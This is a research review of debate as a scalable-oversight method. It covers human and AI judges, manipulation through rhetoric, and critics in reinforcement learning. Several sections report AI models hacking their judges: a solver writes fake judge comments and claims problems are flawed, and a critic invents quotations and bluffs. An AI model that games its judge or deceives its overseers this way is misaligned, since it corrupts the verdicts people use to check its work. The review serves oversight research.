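Carro and colleagues ran an experiment without hidden text. Its 507 participants judged statements about ten scientific and technical developments, including supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable.

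Each participant chose the statement that seemed true and rated their confidence. Those in the debate conditions then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per speech, and chose again. The researchers told participants not to look anything up. Nobody judged more than one debate, so the judges could not learn from experience.

In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people. Of those who started out wrong, 35% switched to the true statement, while 11% of those who started out right switched to the false one. In consultancy, with 80 people, 41% of those who started out wrong and 44% of those who started out right switched, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after a debate.

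An accuracy of 57.6% is far from reliable. With 92 people, the margin of error runs from about 47% to 67%, so the experiment shows that debate improved the judges' accuracy but not that they ended up better than chance. Their starting accuracy was also unusually low. If that was partly bad luck, judges who were guessing would have moved back towards 50% on a second attempt without learning anything.

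People in two other conditions also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with anyone, so including them gives a more reliable estimate. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% after reading a debate, with 58 people switching from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is about ten points rather than 16.

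Suppose that a debate either leads the judge to the right answer or leaves the judge guessing. An accuracy of 58.6% would then mean that about one debate in six did the former, compared with about two in three for the 84% in Michael's study. On average, training on verdicts like those in Carro's study would still favour honesty, but only weakly, and on some questions it would probably reward lying.

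To stop the two debaters from drifting towards the same position, the researchers required each to stay consistent with a general claim about the subject, which made the liar's job harder. The debater defending the false statement about American policy had to argue that nobody had built reliable supersonic airliners, while its opponent described Concorde carrying passengers from 1976. Without this rule, the liar could have accepted that Concorde had flown and lied only about the policy. But the truthful debater could not prove that Concorde had flown, so a judge who had never heard of it had only one debater's confident statement against the other's.

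Accuracy depended a good deal on people's prior beliefs. Among those who began with the false general belief, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most still chose the false statement. Among those who began with the true belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically reliable on its own.

The researchers also tested whether a debate teaches people about the wider subject. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same development. They were right 50.6% of the time on the question they answered before the debate and 58.4% on the one afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

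Judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. If an overseer kept only verdicts from judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% of those verdicts would be right, but the overseer would discard almost three quarters of all verdicts.

### More than one judge

One possible remedy for unreliable judges is to use several. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 216 people each judge a debate alone, and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before reading the debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the 65.3% was the highest accuracy for human judges in the study.

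The weighting may have contributed little. Weighted voting was right in 47 of the 72 groups and a simple majority vote in 45. With so few groups, the true accuracy of weighted voting could be anywhere from about 54% to 75%. The groups' composition made a much larger difference. Weighted voting was right in 86% of groups where most members began with the true general belief and in 44% of groups where most began with the false one. An overseer who doesn't know the answer can't deliberately choose jurors who begin with the true belief.

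If each judge were right 58.6% of the time and erred independently, the majority vote of a panel of about 55 judges would be right 90% of the time. But a misleading argument can fool many judges who read the same debate, and on a question where most judges choose the false answer, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

Discussing the debates did not help either. In another condition, small groups discussed a debate for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a mixed version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

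A less expected result was that in panels made up entirely of AI judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers instructed some judges to begin with a true general belief and others with a false one, then let them discuss each debate. In panels of three copies of the same model, minority judges assigned the true belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those assigned the false belief gave up the wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Yet minority judges with the true belief had been slightly more confident on average than those with the false belief.

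Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that false positions may persuade better than true ones when both sides are otherwise equally placed. That would be a serious problem for debate, but there are good reasons for caution. Once the researchers allowed for confidence, the difference in the three-judge panels could have been due to chance. Instructions may also have affected the result, since a model told to hold a belief it would normally reject might maintain it more firmly. The experiment also involved judges trying to agree rather than debaters trying to win. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed. Minority judges in mixed panels of seven gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. These results support using varied judges more strongly than they support the idea that falsehood has an advantage.

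### Rhetoric that helps either side

A debater can also try to win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. The researchers had one debater accuse the real culprit and the other accuse the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. Both debaters knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts. The 369 judges had not read the stories, and each judged one debate.

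In 64 of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Some rewrites kept returning to the facts the speaker had presented first (anchoring). Others used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options, added jargon, or made the speeches longer. The rewrites were split evenly between debaters who accused the culprit and debaters who accused the innocent suspect. The table shows how far each technique moved verdicts towards the side that used it.

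| Technique | Shift in verdicts (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Faulty reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four combined | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined effect is clear, but none of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect alone. Only about 75 people judged each kind of manipulation, so the experiment can't show which technique works best or whether all of them work.

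The researchers' selection of debates probably made the effect larger. They showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched its verdict towards the manipulated side and none switched away. They revised any debate that failed this test until it passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulation that had already swayed an AI judge, and unscreened jargon or padding might have less effect. However, the screening is fairly realistic for estimating what a deceptive AI system could achieve, since training that rewards winning also favours tactics that work.

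The experiment didn't test judges who heard only one side, so it doesn't show whether debate makes judges easier or harder to manipulate. The same tricks might have worked better without an opponent.

The judges' overall accuracy may be more worrying. The published figures imply that they identified the culprit in about 51% of debates, whether or not one side had used a manipulative technique. Accusing the real culprit therefore gave a debater almost no advantage, while using one of the techniques added 8.6 points. Training an AI system on these verdicts would have rewarded rhetoric more than finding the truth.

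Accuracy on individual stories varied widely around that average. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, 72% were right about one story and only 29% about another. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, the decisive clue was the marks that a guest's high heels had left in the carpet. Many judges instead suspected a colonel whose baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. Of the judges who relied on physical evidence in that case, 85% were right, compared with 25% of the others. Telling judges what kind of evidence to look for might therefore help, although the clue that solves one story may not appear in another.

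Judges were also much more accurate when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the order was the same in every version of a story. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so judges could have been less accurate in the second pair because the culprit was harder to identify.

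Most judges did not notice the manipulation. They reported bias in 55% of the rewritten debates and 49% of the unaltered ones. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulated side. Judges who identified it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but they were no better at finding the culprit. This resembles the general distrust that prebunking sometimes causes.

Even judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half of the time here, unlike the most confident judges in Carro's study. An overseer who plans to keep only confident verdicts would first need to check that confidence predicts accuracy on the kind of question being judged.

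### Why the results differ

For each experiment, the table lists accuracy after a debate, followed by accuracy in the comparison condition. The comparison conditions range from no help to most of what a debate provides, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which condition the researchers chose.

| Study | Task | What the judge couldn't see or had little time to read | Compared with | Accuracy | Sample |
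|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Questions about stories | Story, open for 90 seconds | Quotations without arguments | No gain | 194 judges |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Questions about stories | Story, open for a few minutes | Quotations without arguments | 72.2% and 74.8% | 16 judges |
| Michael and colleagues | Questions about stories | Whole story, apart from verified quotations | Consultancy | 84% and 74% | – |
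| Khan and colleagues | Questions about stories | Whole story, apart from verified quotations | No help | 88% and 60% | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | The AI systems' reference sources | Consultancy | 70.1% and 60.0% | 68 judges, 896 sessions |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine and Lojban | Nothing | Talking to the model without reading both arguments | 73% and 69% | 192 judges |
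| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | Nothing | Consultancy | 57.6% and 48.8% | 92 and 80 judges |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | Whole story | Debates without added rhetoric | About 51% in both | 297 and 72 judges |

Checkable evidence probably explains much of the gap between the 84% and 88% in the story experiments and the 58% in Carro's. Debaters can often settle a dispute about a story by pointing to a sentence that the judge can read and trust, but when they disagree about whether Concorde carried passengers, a judge who can't look it up is left with two contradictory claims. The COVID-19 debates fall in between, because the debaters cited sources but their claims take some expertise to assess.

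Quotations would have helped judges much less in the detective debates, where both sides already had to keep to the facts of the story. The false side still won nearly half of the time by selecting and interpreting those facts. AI systems that promoted conspiracy theories with accurate claims used much the same method. A rule against fabrication therefore helps most when the false answer conflicts with a particular fact, and least when the judge has to weigh many facts that support different answers.

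The choice of comparison also explains why the earliest studies look so negative. In the one-round experiment, judges who had the arguments and quotations did better than judges who had only the story, and reporting that comparison alone would have made debate look successful. Khan's judges might have gained much less if the comparison group had seen the same quotations without the arguments.

None of these experiments trained an AI debater on the verdicts of human judges. The models argued for falsehoods because the researchers told them to, and had no chance to learn which falsehoods succeed. Critics had no chance to learn which replies work either, so it is hard to say which side would gain more from practice. The detective study suggests that debaters could practise on AI judges instead of human ones, since its rewritten speeches were screened only by six AI models and still swayed human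 judges.

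## Debates judged by AI models, and debate as a training method

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge. These judges usually do better after a debate than after consultancy, but debate often adds little when the judge can see all the evidence. When researchers train models on these verdicts, adding a critic helps keep the answers accurate, although the critic may learn to bluff.

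### What an AI judge can stand in for

AI judges are fast and cheap. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used about five million language model calls to cover nine tasks. Researchers can also choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters without hiding a text from the judge.

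The results apply most directly to a developer who plans to train a system on an AI judge's verdicts, and they are weaker evidence about human judges. The AI judge and the debaters have often learned from similar data, so they may share blind spots that a person would not have. The judge may also have seen the questions in training. Developers mostly train models to answer questions, not to judge debates, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this makes their judges worse at using a debate than they could be.

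In their experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and equal or weaker models judged. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but this is a weak test because the consultant argued for the false answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline to beat. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read, debate beat answering without the article, though judges did better still when they could read it. On mathematics, logic and other tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had a small advantage or none.

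The researchers also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI systems. In consultancy, judges found the AI equally convincing whether it chose the right or the wrong answer. When an opponent argued against it, judges were slightly less likely to accept its right answers and much less likely to accept its wrong ones.

### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it. A critic then stated whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. No model had to argue for a position it rejected, so consultancy was a fairer comparison here than in most earlier studies.

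The researchers tested five pairs of debater and judge, and scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no reliable difference for the other two.

For the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. This improvement is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. However, one of the three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, had tended to reject correct solutions, and most of its changed verdicts were new approvals.

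The judges that benefited also checked what the critic said. If a critic names an input on which a program gives the wrong output, the judge can trace the program to verify the claim. gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that didn't benefit, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. It tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it. Its critic was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and five pairs are too few to tell which problem mattered more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) later added mathematics problems and again found gains only for judges above some level of ability.

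Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the pairs that had benefited, removing the later speeches left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. The procedure therefore takes little computation, but it is also more like asking for a second opinion than a contest. Because the critic was free to agree, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a skilled critic had to attack correct solutions.

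### AI judges who already know the answer

Carro and colleagues found that human judges improved after reading debates about science and technology. When they gave the same kind of debate to AI judges, the results varied widely.

| AI judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
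| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically reliable. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefits of debate may not extend to weaker AI supervisors.

Differences in starting accuracy explain part of the contrast between AI and human judges. If an AI judge that started at 85% switched answers at the same rates as people in the main human condition (35% from wrong to right, 11% from right to wrong), its accuracy would fall to about 81%, because it would start with far more right answers than wrong ones.

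Gemma's fall is much too large for this explanation, since it ended near chance. AI judges told to hold a false general belief were also mostly harder to correct than people who held the corresponding belief. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% to 8% correct and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20%, while the people went from 20% to 44%. A model told to believe something is probably a poor substitute for a person who believes it.

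### Models that argue for their own views

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested a different version of the claim that lying is hard. Someone who says something false but believes it isn't lying, so the researchers first asked four models for their views on 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and all four won more often when they defended the position they had originally favoured.

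The sincere side's advantage doesn't come from arguing for the truth, because the questions have no agreed true answers. It may not come from sincerity either. The models had similar views on some conflicts. For example, all of them ranked obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge had the same preference, that side would tend to win no matter who argued for it. On a given question, the judge chose the same position in about 85% of its verdicts, across different debaters and speaking orders. Another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments and rated those that went against the speaker's own view as clearer and more relevant. So the sincere side seems to have won despite having worse arguments, which suggests that the judge's own opinion explains much of the advantage.

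A better test would use questions on which two models disagree and have each model argue both sides. If sincerity helps, the model that believes a position should defend it more successfully than the model that doesn't. Even then, in a debate between two copies of a mistaken model, sincerity would help the copy arguing for the false answer.

### Training models to win

The experiments so far used models with no training in debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model to win debates against itself about stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, couldn't read the stories. The training rewarded the model only for the judge's confidence in its answer, whether or not that answer was right. The judge was still about four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with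 the untrained ones. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

After training, debaters quoted the story almost twice as much, while consultants seemed to quote it less and mostly repeated the same quotations in their second speech. The debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with a different judge, GPT-4o. This was much less true of the consultants, which had apparently learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

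In Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, refutation added very little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading speeches that two consultants had written without seeing each other's. Debates with one round, in which neither side could respond to the other, worked as well as debates with two. The truthful side probably won because the story contained better evidence for it. The results are some evidence that training debaters to win can favour truth, but almost no evidence that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

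### Adding a critic to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's scores replace human ratings in training. The weakness is reward hacking, or in this case judge hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores from the judge instead of learning to do the task.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. They used the known answers to measure accuracy but not to train the model. The model played Alice, who solved the problem. In the debate version, it also played Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

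Without Bob, Alice's scores kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to use authoritative language, to claim that problems were flawed and to write comments as if she were the judge. About 90% of her answers included such comments by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, the judge's ability to recognise correct answers stayed about the same, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

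Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with Bob, the critic (74.7%), than without him (72.6%). Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because on a task without known answers a developer can't see when accuracy begins to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The team then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Alice's accuracy held up best when she could answer Bob's criticism, less well when she couldn't, and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, her accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the normal judge and Bob's criticism alone. Rebuttals had made no difference with the normal judge, so they seem to help mainly when the judge can't work out the answer for itself.

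### What the critic learned

These results favour truth in Alice's solutions but not in Bob's criticism. Bob gained only when the judge rejected the solution, and Alice was right about three quarters of the time, so he mostly attacked correct answers. In the experiments with the weakened judge, he invented quotations, falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and put his claims in bold and capitals. When Alice could reply, she copied his style. Instructing Bob to confirm correct solutions didn't help, because training rewarded him for getting them rejected.

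Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think that critics will exploit the judge unless a developer restricts them in some way like this. A limit of 150 words or fewer kept the contest balanced, but it also prevents a truthful critic from explaining a subtle error. The DeepMind team describes similar work by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver's accuracy also rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

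One possible reason Alice becomes more accurate, even though Bob is so unreliable, is that a real error gives Bob something the judge can confirm, while a bluff works about equally well against any solution. Suppose Bob wins 30% of the time against correct solutions and 60% of the time against wrong ones. The judge makes many mistakes, but Alice wins 70% of the time with a correct solution and only 40% with a wrong one. If bluffing became so effective that Bob won 90% of the time against both, being correct would no longer help her win.

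Two further tests distinguished knowing the correct answer from persuading the judge of it. In the first, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. In the second, they used the known answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Bob could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but he was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. A truthful critic who knows the answer may therefore lose just because the judge is hard to persuade or inconsistent.

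### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Since a debate depends on its judge, developers need to know how quickly a model will learn to exploit that judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against various judges and found that the judge's own quality seemed to matter more than the gap in ability between the model and its judge. Models deceived better judges less thoroughly. The experiments were too small to rule out an effect of the gap, and most of the judges were larger than the models they supervised, whereas overseers worry about models that are larger than their judges.

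In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a less compute-intensive method to study how debate changes this process. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each problem and selected the ones that a weaker judge scored highest. On programming problems, stricter selection produced solutions that won more often but were correct less often, so judge hacking occurred even without training. Letting a critic speak before the judge scored each solution reversed the fall in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and visual logic puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

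Selecting the most damaging criticisms as well made no clear difference. The DeepMind team, however, found in preliminary tests that critics not trained alongside Alice were no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because long training gives a model many more chances to discover what a fixed critic overlooks than choosing among 20 existing solutions does. Arcadia also drew its main results from only 28 problems, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

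### AI critiques for human reviewers

A critic can also help people without a formal debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their own work was harder to criticise. On most tasks, the improvement in critiquing outweighed the added difficulty, which is encouraging for oversight of stronger models. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models could detect flaws they didn't describe in their critiques.

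McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. For naturally occurring errors in AI-written code, reviewers preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the AI critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But they sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. People working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and invented fewer.

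Invented flaws matter most when real ones are rare. Suppose a critic finds the flaw in 80% of bad programs and invents one in 20% of good programs. If half of the programs are bad, four in five of its objections are correct. If only one program in 20 is bad, more than four in five of its objections are wrong, and a busy reviewer may stop reading them.

AI critics now also find errors in the tests that developers use to measure AI. In debates on a set of programming tasks, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found cases where the automatic tests didn't match the written instructions, and used them to build a corrected version of the set. In such cases, the critic can point to a sentence and a test that contradict each other, so a reviewer can confirm the problem without trusting the critic.
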